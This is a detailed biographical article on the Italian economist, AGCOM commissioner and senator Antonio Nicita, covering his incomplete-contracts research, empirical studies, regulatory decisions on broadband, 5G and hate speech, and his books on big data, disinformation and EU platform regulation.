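# Antonio Nicita: economist, communications regulator and Italian senator

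## Training and early career in law and economics, 1987–2014

Antonio Nicita, born in Syracuse in 1968, is an Italian economist who teaches economic policy at LUMSA University. Since 2022 he has sat in the Italian Senate for the Partito Democratico (PD), the country's main centre-left party. He came to politics from research in law and economics, which studies how legal rules affect incentives, costs and behaviour.

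Scholars of law and economics treat a speeding fine much like a price, and ask how many drivers will slow down because of it and what else they will do differently. They study contracts in the same way. No contract can specify what happens in every future circumstance, and economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. Nicita wrote his doctoral thesis on what makes the parties keep their word when the contract doesn't cover a situation or a judge couldn't check the facts.

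Nicita worked as a young economist for Italy's competition authority, AGCM (Autorità garante della concorrenza e del mercato), and sat on the board of the communications regulator, AGCOM (Autorità per le garanzie nelle comunicazioni), from 2014 to 2020. AGCM reviews mergers and investigates firms that abuse a dominant position in almost any industry. AGCOM regulates telecommunications, media and post. Much of its work is setting rules in advance, such as the terms on which a rival may use the former monopolist's telephone network.

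### The degrees and the hold-up problem

Nicita studied economics and social science at Bocconi University in Milan from 1987 to 1992. He graduated with the highest marks and won the university's gold medal for the best student of his year, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Nicita, 2022). His thesis, supervised by Domenico Siniscalco and Stefano Zamagni, was on climate change and the protection of global commons, which are shared resources that nobody owns, such as the atmosphere.

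He did his doctorate in economics at the University of Siena from 1994 to 1997, spending September 1995 to February 1996 at Cambridge as a visiting researcher on the theory of the firm and industrial organisation. Ugo Pagano and the Cambridge theorist Frank Hahn supervised his thesis, "Endogenous Enforcement in Incomplete Contracts". He went on to write and edit with Pagano for two decades.

An invented example illustrates the problem behind that title. A supplier can spend 60 on a machine that makes a part only one carmaker wants. The part is worth 100 to the carmaker, and the two agree on a price of 80, so each expects to gain 20. Once the supplier has paid for the machine, the carmaker demands a lower price, making a complaint about quality that no court could verify. The supplier's only alternative is to scrap the machine for 10, and the carmaker has nowhere else to buy the part. Trading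 is therefore worth 90 more to the pair than walking away. If they split that 90 evenly, the supplier ends up with 10 + 45 = 55, which is less than the machine cost. A supplier who expects this will not buy the machine, and the pair lose a joint gain of 40.

Economists call this hold-up. In *The Problem of the Hold Up Problem*, Nicita and Sepe describe the standard conclusion that fear of a forced renegotiation leads people to invest too little in assets useful only within one relationship.

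Nicita co-wrote a 2005 textbook on the economics of contracts with Vincenzo Scoppa. Scoppa's *Contratti Incompleti Ed Enforcement Endogeno* surveys ways to achieve "endogenous" enforcement, which comes from the deal itself and not from a court. Parties can design an agreement that each finds worthwhile to honour because a defaulter will be punished. The punishment may come from the other party or from outsiders, such as future partners who refuse to deal with a cheat.

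Nicita's own contribution was to let the parties change their outside options, meaning what each could get by walking away, which the standard models took as given. Nicita (1999) argued in *Incomplete Contracts, Asset Specificity and Overinvestment* that over-investment can then serve as an "endogenous enforcement device". In the earlier illustration, the supplier could instead spend 70 on a more adaptable machine, whose output another customer would buy for 50. Walking away would then be worth 50 to the supplier, and dealing with the carmaker would add another 50. Splitting that addition evenly gives the supplier 50 + 25 = 75, which covers the 70 it spent, so it builds the machine. It spends 10 more than the job needs, but the two firms now share a gain of 30, where before they had nothing. Nicita also described a second route, in which the investor spends more on assets specific to the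 relationship and thereby worsens the other side's alternatives.

He applied the idea to why firms exist. New Institutional economists explain firms largely as a remedy for the difficulties of contracting. Nicita (1999) argued in *Endogenous Outside Options Incomplete Contracts and the Nature of the Firm* that some of their main conclusions might reverse once outside options can change. Different ways of governing a firm could then coexist, each a second-best answer to market failure.

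This theory describes what could happen under stated assumptions. Nicita later applied it with the legal scholar Simone Sepe to General Motors' takeover of Fisher Body, the maker of its car bodies, which economists have debated for decades as an example of hold-up. In *Incomplete Contracts and Competition* (2010), Nicita and Sepe suggested that General Motors needed to control the Fisher brothers' outside options. This is a new interpretation of one merger, and a single case cannot show how often firms behave this way.

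### Competition authority, Siena, Yale, Rome

In July 1997, with his doctorate nearly finished, Nicita joined AGCM as an economist. He stayed until March 2000, dividing his time between the research office and the investigation unit, where he worked on mergers and abuse-of-dominance cases. Some of these involved a margin squeeze, in which a firm that owns a network charges rivals so much for access, relative to its own retail price, that they cannot make a profit.

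He then returned to Siena as an assistant professor in March 2000 and was associate professor of economic policy from November 2001 until August 2012. He directed the university's doctorate in law and economics for nine of those years. He also held shorter teaching posts at Nancy, Paris X, LUISS in Rome and the European University Institute, where he taught telecoms and media regulation.

Nicita spent the academic year 2005–06 at Yale Law School as a Fulbright scholar, working with Alan Schwartz and with Guido Calabresi, a judge and one of the founders of law and economics. In 2005 he co-founded the Italian Society of Law and Economics (SIDE), and he became its general secretary. He was elected to the board of the International Society for New Institutional Economics in 2006 and to the board of the European Association of Law and Economics in 2008. In September 2012 he moved to La Sapienza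 in Rome, again as associate professor of economic policy.

### Drivers, governments and broadband

Much of the work Nicita published while at Siena is statistical, and he wrote most of it with younger colleagues. The study closest to Calabresi's interests is about the penalty-points driving licence, which Italy introduced on 1 July 2003. Each driver starts with 20 points and loses some for every recorded offence. Anyone who runs out must take a course and pass a test within 30 days, or face suspension.

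In *The Costs of Avoiding Accidents*, a working paper whose final version appeared in a law and economics journal in 2012, Benedettini and Nicita (2011) asked which rules drivers began to obey under this system, and what harm this might do to others. Drivers lost five points either for not wearing a seat belt or for exceeding the speed limit by between 10 and 40 km/h. A calculating driver in a hurry gains more from speeding than from leaving the belt off, so he buckles up and risks losing points only for speeding. Benedettini and Nicita call this the substitution effect. Wearing the belt may also endanger others. The American economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people who feel better protected drive less carefully, which shifts part of the danger onto those outside the car.

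To test this, they used monthly counts of police tickets from 2001 to 2008 and the national statistics institute's figures for road deaths and injuries. Their main estimates of the reform's effect compare the two years on either side of July 2003, controlling for the numbers of speed cameras, patrol cars and vehicles, as well as rainfall, unemployment, and fuel and alcohol prices.

Seat-belt offences fell by about 69 per cent, speeding and drunk-driving offences by about 21 per cent each, and accidents by about 10.5 per cent. The effect on speeding and drunk-driving faded with time. Over the whole period, each 1 per cent fall in seat-belt offences was associated with 0.13 per cent fewer drivers and passengers killed or injured, and 0.18 per cent more pedestrians. Benedettini and Nicita found no such link in the two years before the reform, but a stronger one in the two years after it, when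 the same fall was associated with 0.28 per cent fewer drivers and passengers killed or injured, and 0.34 per cent more pedestrians.

The two percentages are similar, but the effect on people inside vehicles is much larger in absolute terms. In an average month of the study, about 26,270 people inside vehicles were killed or injured, compared with 1,660 pedestrians. A 1 per cent fall in belt offences therefore corresponds to roughly 34 fewer casualties among vehicle occupants and 3 more among pedestrians. The harm to pedestrians matters because they did not choose the risk, but on these numbers it is much smaller than the benefit.

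The evidence for the substitution effect is weaker than for the Peltzman effect. National monthly totals cannot show whether individual drivers wore seat belts to save points that they could then risk by speeding, and speeding tickets fell after the reform. Italy also sharply raised the fine for seat belt offences at the same time, which alone could have led many people to buckle up. Benedettini and Nicita mention the higher fine but treat it as strengthening the substitution.

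They recommended punishing seat-belt offences with fines alone, deducting more points for speeding and drunk driving, and giving drivers fewer points at the start. None of this was an argument for abolishing the points licence, which later evidence has supported. In *The Effects of Different Sanctions on Driving Behavior*, Bruzzone, Castriota and Tonin (2021) compared the points system with Italy's later road-homicide law, which sets heavy penalties for the rare cases in which a driver kills or injures someone, and found that deaths and injuries fell more under the points system.

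Nicita also studied the politics of market reform with the economist Filippo Belloc. A state privatises when it sells its shares in a company and liberalises when it lets competitors into the market, though people often treat the two as the same. A state that privatises a monopoly without liberalising the market turns a public monopoly into a private one. In an early paper covering three decades, *The political determinants of liberalization* (2011), Belloc and Nicita reported results that conflicted with the conventional view that right-wing governments promote both reforms.

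In 2014, Belloc, Nicita and Sepe published a fuller test, *Disentangling liberalization and privatization policies*. They used OECD indicators of entry barriers and public ownership for air travel, telecommunications, electricity, gas, post and rail in 30 countries between 1975 and 2007, a total of 4,774 observations. They related the yearly change in each indicator to the political leaning of the government in office the year before, so that a new cabinet would not be credited with its predecessor's reforms. They estimated liberalization and privatization jointly because governments tend to decide on them together.

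Left-wing and right-wing governments both privatised and liberalised, but the right privatised more intensively and the left liberalised more intensively. Low state ownership also encouraged later liberalisation, and low entry barriers encouraged later privatisation. The pattern held when Belloc and colleagues restricted the data to the years after 1980 and when they checked for countries with extreme values.

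Belloc and colleagues acknowledge that their regressions cannot explain why the parties differ. One possible reason they raise is that a state gets a better price for a monopoly if it sells before opening the market. The indicators cover only entry conditions and shareholdings, so a country can score well on both while its customers see little change in price or service. Classifying every governing party in 30 countries as left, right or centre is also imprecise, and they had to correct the World Bank's coding for Italy and Hungary.

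The third study is the closest to Nicita's later job. In *Whither policy design for broadband penetration?*, Belloc, Nicita and Rossi (2012) asked which public policies raise the number of fixed broadband subscriptions, using data on 30 OECD countries from 1995 to 2010. They separated supply-side policies, which help to get networks built, from demand-side policies, which give people reasons or means to subscribe. Both kinds helped at first. Once broadband had spread widely, only the demand-side policies still appeared to have a positive effect, and that effect grew. Subscriptions also rose with market competition. The results suggest that governments should at some point shift money from subsidies for cable to measures that bring in the remaining households, though a comparison between countries can give only a rough idea of when.

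### Ministers, the OECD and private clients

Nicita advised public bodies while he did this research. According to his CV, he was academic coordinator of an AGCOM research project on broadband in 2006–07, and in the first half of 2007 he advised the International Competition Network, a forum of competition authorities, on network industries. From July 2007 to March 2008 he belonged to the technical secretariat of the communications minister, Paolo Gentiloni. Rutgers Business Review's *Antonio Nicita*, a short biography, gives 2006–07 as the dates he advised the minister. From September 2007 to June 2008 he also belonged to a unit in Prime Minister Romano Prodi's office that assessed the quality of regulation and looked for ways to simplify it.

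From February 2008 to June 2010 he was a national expert for the OECD and helped draft its report on regulatory reform in Italy. Then, until September 2012, he served the European Commission's competition department as a monitoring trustee, someone who checks that a company keeps the promises it made to settle a case. His work included the sale of gas pipelines by the Italian energy group ENI.

From February 2003 Nicita was also a senior partner at Studio Economico, a consultancy that advised companies in regulatory and competition proceedings. He lists Telecom Italia, Vodafone, Fastweb, Sky, Qualcomm and "Hutchinson" as clients in telecommunications and media, and the UK and Italian stock exchanges, the Italian banking association and the consumer-goods firm Manetti & Roberts as clients in other sectors. Because the list includes both Telecom Italia, the former telephone monopolist, and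 its competitors, it does not show him siding with either. Several of these clients were companies that AGCOM regulates.

The end date of the consultancy therefore matters, but it is uncertain. Nicita's CV lists June 2014 as the end of the consultancy and November 2014 as the start of his term at AGCOM. The second date is wrong. He took his seat on 9 January 2014, after making the legally required declarations that he had no incompatible interests, as AGCOM (2014) announced that day. If the consultancy did end in June, it overlapped with his term by about five months. But the CV is ten months off on the start of his term, so it is poor evidence for when the consultancy ended, and it does not establish that he advised any client after joining the board.

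## Commissioner at AGCOM, 2014–2020

When Nicita joined AGCOM's board in January 2014, he became a regulator of companies he had advised as a consultant. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament, had elected him on 14 November 2013. He replaced Maurizio Dècina, who had resigned that September for serious personal reasons (AGCOM, 2013).

### The election and the workings of the board

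AGCOM's board consists of a president and four commissioners. The Chamber and the Senate each elect two commissioners by secret ballot, and each member votes for only one name, according to the Camera dei deputati's briefing *L'Autorità per le Garanzie nelle Comunicazioni (AGCOM)* (2020). When two seats are open, a majority that wants both has to split its votes, so the opposition can often win one. In 2012 the Chamber elected Dècina with 163 votes and Antonio Martusciello with 148. In November 2013 it had only one seat to fill, and 297 deputies voted for Nicita. The government nominates the president, and the relevant parliamentary committees must approve the nominee by a two-thirds majority. Angelo Marcello Cardani was president throughout Nicita's term.

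AGCOM members may not do consultancy or any other professional work while in office, and they may not work for communications companies for at least four years afterwards. These rules do not cover what a member did before appointment, though someone could still have objected to Nicita's past clients.

The online newspaper Blitz quotidiano reported at the time that deputies of the Five Star Movement, then in opposition, called Nicita's CV very respectable but complained that the parties had shared out the post among themselves. The deputies had put forward their own candidate, a university professor whom they chose from the CVs that applicants had sent to the Chamber. In that month's debate, ties to regulated companies came up in relation to another candidate, Antonio Sassano, who chaired a supervisory body at Telecom Italia. Blitz quotidiano reported no such objection to Nicita, and no comment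 from him on his consultancy.

AGCOM divides much of its work between two committees, each made up of the president and two commissioners. One handles infrastructure and networks, including frequencies and access to telephone lines, and the other handles services and products, including advertising, copyright and the protection of minors. Nicita sat on the infrastructure committee, at first with Antonio Preto. After Preto died, Mario Morcellini took his place in March 2017, as AGCOM announced in *Si è insediato oggi il nuovo commissario, Mario Morcellini* (2017).

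The full board takes the most important decisions after one or two commissioners, acting as rapporteurs, present the file. Nicita was a rapporteur on network access, 5G, big data and hate speech, so he had particular responsibility for those files, though he did not necessarily write the rules or get everything he wanted in them. Individual votes are harder to trace. Critics called the board's change to television frequency fees a huge discount for the broadcasters Rai and Mediaset. Blitz quotidiano reported that commissioners linked to the centre-right and the centrist UDC had supplied the majority for the change, but it did not report how Nicita voted.

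### Access to the fixed network

Telecom Italia, which now trades as TIM, owned the lines into most Italian homes. Its competitors had to rent those lines from it while it tried to win their customers. AGCOM could set the rent and require TIM to treat rivals as it treated its own sales division. Under rules from 2015, AGCOM based wholesale prices on the costs of an efficient network. It also tested TIM's retail offers before launch to check that an efficient rival paying those wholesale prices could match them. The test guards against the margin squeeze, which Nicita had worked on at AGCM.

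AGCOM reviews these rules every few years. In December 2018 the board opened a consultation on a new draft, with Cardani and Nicita as rapporteurs (*Avvio della consultazione pubblica sull'analisi del mercato dei servizi di accesso*, 2018). The review had to take account of TIM's voluntary plan for legal separation, which means moving the network into a separate company that may keep the same owner. The board sent its analysis to the European Commission in June 2019 and adopted the final decision on 18 July.

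In that decision AGCOM (2019) reviewed what its earlier rules had achieved. Networks capable of at least 30 megabits per second reached 24 per cent of Italian homes and other premises in 2014 and 90 per cent in 2018, while the EU average rose from 68 to 83 per cent. TIM's service to its rivals also improved, as unfilled orders for new lines, which had at times exceeded 7 per cent of the total, settled below 0.5 per cent.

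AGCOM credited much of this to its own regulation. It had made TIM rent out the copper between the street cabinet and the home, so that a competitor could lay fibre as far as the cabinet and use TIM's wire for the rest. But Italy was also well placed for this kind of upgrade, because copper connections slow down with distance and TIM's customers were on average closer to their cabinet or exchange than those of any comparable network in Europe. The 90 per cent figure includes these part-copper lines. Full fibre reached only 24 per cent of premises, against an EU average that AGCOM put at 60 per cent.

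Few Italians had signed up for faster broadband. Take-up was 24 per cent for connections above 30 megabits per second, compared with 41 per cent across the EU, and 9 per cent for those above 100, compared with 20 per cent. In his 2012 study with Belloc and Rossi, Nicita had found that measures to encourage demand matter more once broadband has spread. AGCOM had few such measures available. One was to require operators to label their offers with coloured symbols, so that customers could tell full fibre from part-copper lines.

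The July 2019 decision kept a wholesale service called central access under regulation everywhere except Milan, as AGCOM noted in its next review. A rival using central access buys a ready-made connection and takes over the traffic at a central point in the network. The question of who should own the network was settled on 1 July 2024, when TIM's fixed network was sold to FiberCop, a company controlled by the American investment firm KKR, according to AGCOM (2026). Nicita's documented role in these events was as joint rapporteur for the 2018 draft.

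### Frequencies for 5G

Italy's budget law for 2018 required the release of three radio frequency bands for 5G mobile networks. AGCOM was to write the rules, and the ministry of economic development was to hold the auction by September. Parliament wanted at least €2.5 billion from the sale and the widest possible coverage. These aims conflict, because a company will pay less for a licence that obliges it to build masts where few people live.

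The board approved the rules on 8 May 2018, with Nicita and Francesco Posteraro as rapporteurs. AGCOM announced in *Adottate le procedure di assegnazione delle frequenze* (2018) that it was the first regulator in Europe to set rules for all three bands.

Frequencies around 700 MHz carry a signal a long way and are the most useful for coverage. AGCOM divided the main part of this band into six blocks and reserved two for a newcomer. In an open auction, established operators may bid more than the frequencies are worth to them to keep a competitor out. Iliad, which had entered the Italian market under the conditions attached to the merger of the operators Wind and 3 Italia, qualified for the reserved blocks.

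The winners in this band also took on coverage duties, which Martino (2018), then head of AGCOM's spectrum office, described in *Regulation and award of 5G pioneer bands in Italy*. Each had to offer 5G to 80 per cent of the population within three years of receiving the frequencies, or four years for a newcomer. Together they had to reach 99.4 per cent of the population within four and a half years, as well as the motorways and high-speed railways. AGCOM allowed them to share networks in the most remote places, where separate ones would make little sense.

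The band between 3.6 and 3.8 GHz carries more data over shorter distances. AGCOM offered it as two lots of 80 MHz and two of 20 MHz, and capped each bidder at 100 MHz. No company could therefore buy both large lots, and a winner without a large lot could get at most 40 MHz. Holders of 80 MHz or more had to give other companies access on fair terms. This mainly helped companies with no frequencies in this part of the spectrum, so it did little for operators that won only small lots.

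AGCOM wrote a "use it or lease it" rule for villages of fewer than 5,000 people. Each auction winner had to list some of these villages, and a winner with at least 80 MHz had to be ready to serve any customer in its listed villages within six months of a request. In villages that no winner had listed, other companies could rent the idle frequencies for a proportionate share of the auction price. In the 26 GHz band, where signals fade quickly and interfere less, each licensee could use the whole band wherever the others had left their portions idle.

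The ministry's minimum prices were high enough to meet the €2.5 billion target if every lot sold. Bidding opened on 13 September 2018 and ended on 2 October, after 171 rounds. The licences run until the end of 2037.

### The inquiry into big data

On 30 May 2017 the board opened a joint inquiry into big data with AGCM and the data protection authority. Nicita was the rapporteur and signed the decision with Cardani.

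AGCOM's *Avvio di un'indagine conoscitiva sui Big Data* (2017) gives the board's reasons for opening the inquiry. Much of the value of personal data comes from reusing it for new purposes, and a user's original consent may not be enough to protect them. Exclusive control of data may also give a company market power. Search engines and social networks use personal profiles to select the news each person sees, which can confine people to opinions like their own. At the launch, AGCOM (2017) added that analysts can often identify people from data that looks anonymous.

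The board also asked whether platforms should have to share some of their data with public bodies. Information about people's health or movements could help governments plan services, but it is commercially valuable to the platforms and sensitive for the people it describes. The decision did not settle how to balance those interests.

The competition lawyer Renato Nazzini welcomed the inquiry but had doubts about how the authorities would conduct it. In *The Italian Big Data Inquiry*, he urged them to take the questions in the right order, gather evidence from several industries, and keep different kinds of problem apart. The last point matters because the three authorities enforce different laws. Two companies could merge their databases and leave customers with less choice even if both had always handled the data lawfully, while a tiny app with no market power could misuse its users' data.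 AGCOM in effect answered that the authorities should study the subject together but that AGCOM should concentrate on communications.

The inquiry could recommend rules but not impose them. The three authorities published joint guidelines and policy recommendations on 2 July 2019, according to the website OFCS. Nicita's documented role in the inquiry was in opening it. He also co-wrote a book on big data, published in 2019.

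### Hate speech and disinformation

Italian law banned broadcasts that incited hatred based on race, sex, religion or nationality, but set no specific fine for violations. AGCOM had relied on persuasion. It issued guidance in 2016, and in February 2018, a month before a general election, it reprimanded broadcasters after its monitors found that coverage of crimes by immigrants was encouraging racial prejudice.

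The board adopted binding rules on 15 May 2019, again with Nicita as rapporteur. The *Regolamento recante disposizioni in materia di rispetto della dignità umana* (2019) defines hate speech as content likely to spread hatred and discrimination, and to incite violence, against a group of people through stereotypes about them. The grounds include ethnicity, religion, gender identity, sexual orientation and disability.

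For an isolated violation, AGCOM would notify the broadcaster and publish the fact on its website. For a systematic or particularly serious one, it would open formal proceedings and could order the broadcaster not to repeat it. A broadcaster risked a fine only if it disobeyed the order.

AGCOM had designed the rules this way partly for legal reasons. In the consultation before the vote, some participants argued that AGCOM had no power to punish breaches of the ban, since the broadcasting code set no penalty for them. AGCOM replied that a 1997 law allowed it to fine anyone who ignored its orders.

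Broadcasters also feared for their editorial freedom and called the draft vague. In response, the board settled on a single definition of hate speech and dropped a detailed list of duties, the criteria for monitoring programmes and a planned committee of experts. The broadcasters' gains were limited, because the preamble to the board's decision still listed eight criteria for judging their conduct, including whether a presenter failed to object when a guest on a live programme broke the rules. These criteria leave AGCOM a good deal of discretion.

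The broadcasters also complained that most hate speech spreads online, while the draft placed nearly all the obligations on them. AGCOM conceded that it had no legal power to regulate content on video-sharing platforms. A 2018 EU directive had extended some duties to the platforms, but Italy had not yet written it into national law. In the meantime, the board promoted codes of conduct and told platforms to report every three months on how they looked for hateful content, but it set no penalty for inadequate monitoring.

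The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 saw improvements in the final text but still found its definition of hate speech too vague. *ARTICOLO 19 commenta la versione definitiva del Regolamento AGCOM sull' hate speech* (2019) explains that international law distinguishes between speech that states must prohibit, speech they may prohibit, and speech that is intolerant but lawful. AGCOM's definition did not make these distinctions. ARTICLE 19 also objected that only organisations could file complaints, so individual targets of hate speech could not go to AGCOM directly. AGCOM had accepted that limit during the consultation, after participants warned of a flood of complaints, but it could still open cases on its own initiative.

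Under these rules a broadcaster could commit a serious violation and receive only a warning. Later legislation introduced fines of between €30,000 and €600,000, as AGCOM (2022) noted when it began to revise the regulation. The next board approved an updated version on 22 February 2023, according to Orsingher Ortu's *AGCOM Approves The New Regulation On Hate Speech* (2023). In 2021, after Nicita's term had ended, the authority's president told a parliamentary committee that there was still no agreed definition of hate speech, though the 2019 regulation had attempted one (AGCOM, 2021).

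AGCOM had even less power over online disinformation. In 2016 it opened an inquiry into digital platforms and the news, and it later reported that it had also held workshops with computer scientists, economists, sociologists and lawyers. Nicita lists disinformation among the subjects he dealt with as a commissioner, but his CV does not link him to any particular decision on it.

### Essays, the OECD and the end of the term

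Nicita also published on these subjects under his own name. "Platform Capitalism" appeared in the journal *Intermedia* in October 2018. "Libertà d'espressione e pluralismo 2.0" (freedom of expression and pluralism 2.0), subtitled "the new dilemmas", followed in the law journal *MediaLaws* in 2019. That year he also contributed "Has the Time Come for a Digital Regulatory Authority?" to a volume from the International Institute of Communications, a policy forum for the industry and its regulators. The question was practical for AGCOM, which had needed two other authorities to study big data and could do little about what platforms published.

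He also sat on an OECD steering group on regulation and emerging technologies, which planned work for the organisation's committee on regulatory policy and its network of economic regulators. His CV gives two starting dates, 2015 in the summary and November 2017 in the detailed entry. Both give 2020 as the end date.

Nicita served out the rest of Dècina's term, which expired with the other members' terms on 25 July 2019. Parliament had not elected a new board by then, so the government extended the old one by decree, at first only for routine and urgent business. It restored the board's full powers in 2020, during the Covid-19 emergency. The new board took office on 2 October 2020, almost seven years after the Chamber had elected Nicita.

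The change of board prompted Vincenzo Vita, a former member of parliament, to criticize AGCOM harshly. In *Agcom, agenda per il nuovo Consiglio, Vincenzo Vita fa la lista*, he argued that the authority had failed to keep up with a rapidly changing media system and called for a break with the past. Vita was not a disinterested observer, since the press had named him in 2013 as a possible candidate for the seat that went to Nicita. His complaint was about the institution as a whole, and it fits AGCOM's record on online platforms better than its record on 5G or broadband coverage.

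## The LUMSA chair, the books and the move into politics, 2019–2022

In February 2019, while still a commissioner at AGCOM, Nicita became full professor of economic policy in the law department of LUMSA, a Catholic university in Rome. Until then he had been an associate professor at La Sapienza, on leave since 2014. He dates that leave to 2014–2020, so it continued after he moved to LUMSA, and he presumably did little teaching there before he left AGCOM in October 2020. His subjects are law and economics, economic policy and competition policy.

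He also became a visiting scholar at the Center for Research in Regulated Industries at Rutgers. In March 2022 he spent two weeks as a visiting fellow at the University of Arizona, according to the Freedom Center's *Visiting Fellow* page.

### A property right in data

Nicita wrote *Big data. Come stanno cambiando il nostro mondo* ("Big data: How they are changing our world", 2019) with Marco Delmastro, the head of AGCOM's economics and statistics service. It came out the year AGCOM's big-data inquiry ended, but the two wrote it under their own names, and it did not commit AGCOM to its views.

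They describe a business that works in a loop. A company records what its users do, processes the records with algorithms, builds models that predict what each user will do next, and makes money from users' attention and data. Using the models generates more data, which improves the next round of predictions.

Trovato (2019), in *Recensione a Marco Delmastro*, a review for the law journal *MediaLaws*, identifies the book's central legal question as whether people who click "accept" are selling data they own or only giving a company permission to handle it. Delmastro and Nicita prefer the first reading. Under the second, a platform collects and analyses the data in-house, nobody ever sees a price, and users get a "free" service without taking part in the market that their attention created. Some readers regard personal data as part of the person and therefore not for sale. Delmastro and Nicita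 reply that calling data inviolable doesn't stop anyone from building a business on them.

Ownership would also let users forbid others from using what is theirs, while a claim to damages would only let them seek compensation after misuse. Guido Calabresi, with whom Nicita had worked at Yale, made this distinction famous among lawyers in the 1970s.

Paradoxically, Delmastro and Nicita propose making data private property so that more people can use them. In their account, a few platforms have already taken private control of data without clear legal title. If users held the title, they could offer the same data to several companies, including the platforms' rivals. Portability rules, which let people take their data to another service, could help, as could rules requiring services to work with one another.

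Trovato admired the book's balance and its avoidance of slogans such as "data is the new oil", but he doubted much of this reasoning. Delmastro and Nicita treat information as a public good, something many people can use at once and that is hard to keep anyone from using. Many companies can use the same personal data, but a platform can stop others from using the data it holds, and its advantage depends on doing so. Delmastro and Nicita partly admit this when they complain that platforms have taken the data for themselves.

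He also thought they had asserted more than argued that it is the user who generates the data. In his example, a customer orders carbonara every Tuesday, and the innkeeper notices and learns to predict the order. The customer only orders lunch, while the innkeeper does the observing and remembering. Online, one click both expresses a choice and records it, but somebody still has to interpret it, because people follow a politician on Twitter out of admiration, contempt or interest in public affairs.

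This is a serious problem for the proposal, because much of the value lies in predictions about things users never disclosed. A right over the raw clicks might leave those predictions with the platform.

It is also unclear whether ownership would make data circulate more. If a person's browsing history were worth €10 a year to an advertiser, few people would spend an evening negotiating over it. Some organisation would have to bargain for thousands of them at once, and its members might prefer to keep their data to themselves. Trovato regards the effect of ownership on circulation as an empirical question. He also points to a conflict between privacy and competition, since limits on sharing data protect users but can also protect the dominant platform from newcomers. The extent of that protection depends on how much data a newcomer needs. Delmastro and Nicita report the counter-argument that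 the returns to extra data rise steeply at first and then fall just as fast.

### The market for truths

Nicita wrote his next book, *Il mercato delle verità* (2021), by himself. It starts from a defence of free speech that the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made in a 1919 dissent. Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is whether an idea can win acceptance in the competition of the market. On this view, the state should leave false ideas alone because better ones will drive them out, as good products drive out bad ones.

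In *The Market for Truths* (the publisher's translation of the title), Nicita (2021) asks why a wide choice of sources leads people away from the truth. He argues that people online are in a market for truths, where sellers supply "plausible facts" to meet demand, rather than an open market of ideas. Distorted and emotional stories seem more credible than plain facts, and algorithms that select news based on each person's data and past choices make polarisation worse. His cases include the pandemic, the 2020 American presidential election and the "birther" story, the false claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States.

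Competition gives buyers what they want. People who buy shoes want them to keep out the rain and soon find out if they don't, but someone who reads a false story about an election seldom loses anything by believing it and may enjoy having their opinion confirmed. More sellers therefore make it easier for readers to find a story that suits them, whether or not it is true. Nicita also discusses information cascades, in which people adopt a belief because many others seem to hold it, although most of those others were copying too.

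This matters for media regulation because regulators have traditionally aimed for pluralism. Nicita examines two approaches. A regulator can ask each broadcaster to treat different views fairly, or it can keep enough competing outlets in business. The second approach does little for a reader who already has thousands of outlets and picks those they agree with.

The last chapter has a section called "the paradox of Ronald Coase". Coase, one of the founders of law and economics, observed in 1974 that intellectuals who want the state to regulate the market for goods usually reject any regulation of the market for ideas. He thought this odd, since the public is hardly better at judging economic policies than at choosing food.

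Nicita's remedy is new public rules. Scaringella (2021), in a short book notice in the magazine column *Inchiostri*, says they are meant to reconcile freedom of expression with a well-functioning democracy. He also discusses the harm that disinformation does to democracy and a right to be informed and not disinformed. Such a right is hard to enforce, because someone has to decide what counts as disinformation. AGCOM had struggled to define even hate speech to its critics' satisfaction. A regulator can avoid ruling on the truth of each story by regulating how platforms select and promote content. This approach fits Nicita's diagnosis better, since he puts much of the blame on selection.

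Scholars disagree about whether to keep the market metaphor. Some consider it dangerous in Europe, where courts balance free expression against other rights. Biondo suggests that it may still be useful because it draws attention to negative externalities, the costs that a transaction imposes on outsiders. A false story about a vaccine, for instance, can harm people who never read it. This point adds support to Nicita's case, since economists commonly regard externalities as a reason to regulate.

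### The European rules for platforms

Nicita returned to the subject with Antonio Manganelli, a professor of antitrust law at LUMSA who had worked at AGCOM and at the British competition authority. They had already written a book together on European telecoms markets. In *Regulating Digital Markets* (2022), they weigh the market value of information against individual privacy and ask what kind of public rules that balance justifies, who should write them and who should enforce them.

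The European Union was then working on two laws covering different parts of the field. One, the Digital Markets Act, addresses the market power of "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. As adopted, it presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes a test of turnover or market value and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A gatekeeper may not favour its own products over rivals' in rankings, or combine personal data from its different services without users' consent. It must let users take their data elsewhere. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a gatekeeper up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

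The Digital Services Act deals with content and applies to far more companies. Any firm that hosts user content must let people report illegal material and must explain any removals. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and act to reduce them. They must offer at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling. The Commission supervises these services, and national authorities, such as AGCOM in Italy, supervise most of the others.

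Manganelli and Nicita judged European digital policy to be incomplete and not yet effective. Their book came out in March 2022, when both acts were still drafts. Its last chapter places the control of private power between antitrust and regulation. A competition authority normally has to prove an abuse after it has happened, which can take years. The Digital Markets Act instead sets duties in advance, as AGCOM had long done for Telecom Italia's network.

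The final laws do part of what Nicita had asked for. Data portability resembles one of the tools in *Big data*, though neither act makes users the owners of their data. Parito's *La disinformazione digitale e le politiche dell'Unione europea* describes an EU strategy of regulating platforms and supporting fact-checkers. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to consider how their systems handle lawful falsehoods, but does not make those falsehoods illegal. Much therefore depends on the platforms' own judgement and on the Commission's willingness to challenge it.

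### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board

In November 2021 Nicita joined the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the European Commission's analysis of a planned law before the Commission proposes it. If a department wants to require a new safety label, for example, its officials must first write an impact assessment that shows how serious the problem is, compares the label with other options, including doing nothing, and estimates the costs. The Board reviews every draft assessment and issues an opinion. If the opinion is negative, the officials must rewrite the draft. The Board also reviews major evaluations of existing laws.

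Nicita had belonged to a similar unit in Romano Prodi's office in 2007–08, and he co-edited a book called *Evidence-based Policy!* in 2021.

The Board had three full-time outside experts and three members from within the Commission, and was chaired by a Commission director-general, according to LUMSA's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board (RSB)*. Nicita's CV calls the Board independent, while LUMSA calls it "semi-independent", which seems fair because the Board is part of the institution it checks. Its remit had recently grown to include the "one in, one out" policy, under which the Commission tries to offset the burdens of a new law by removing others.

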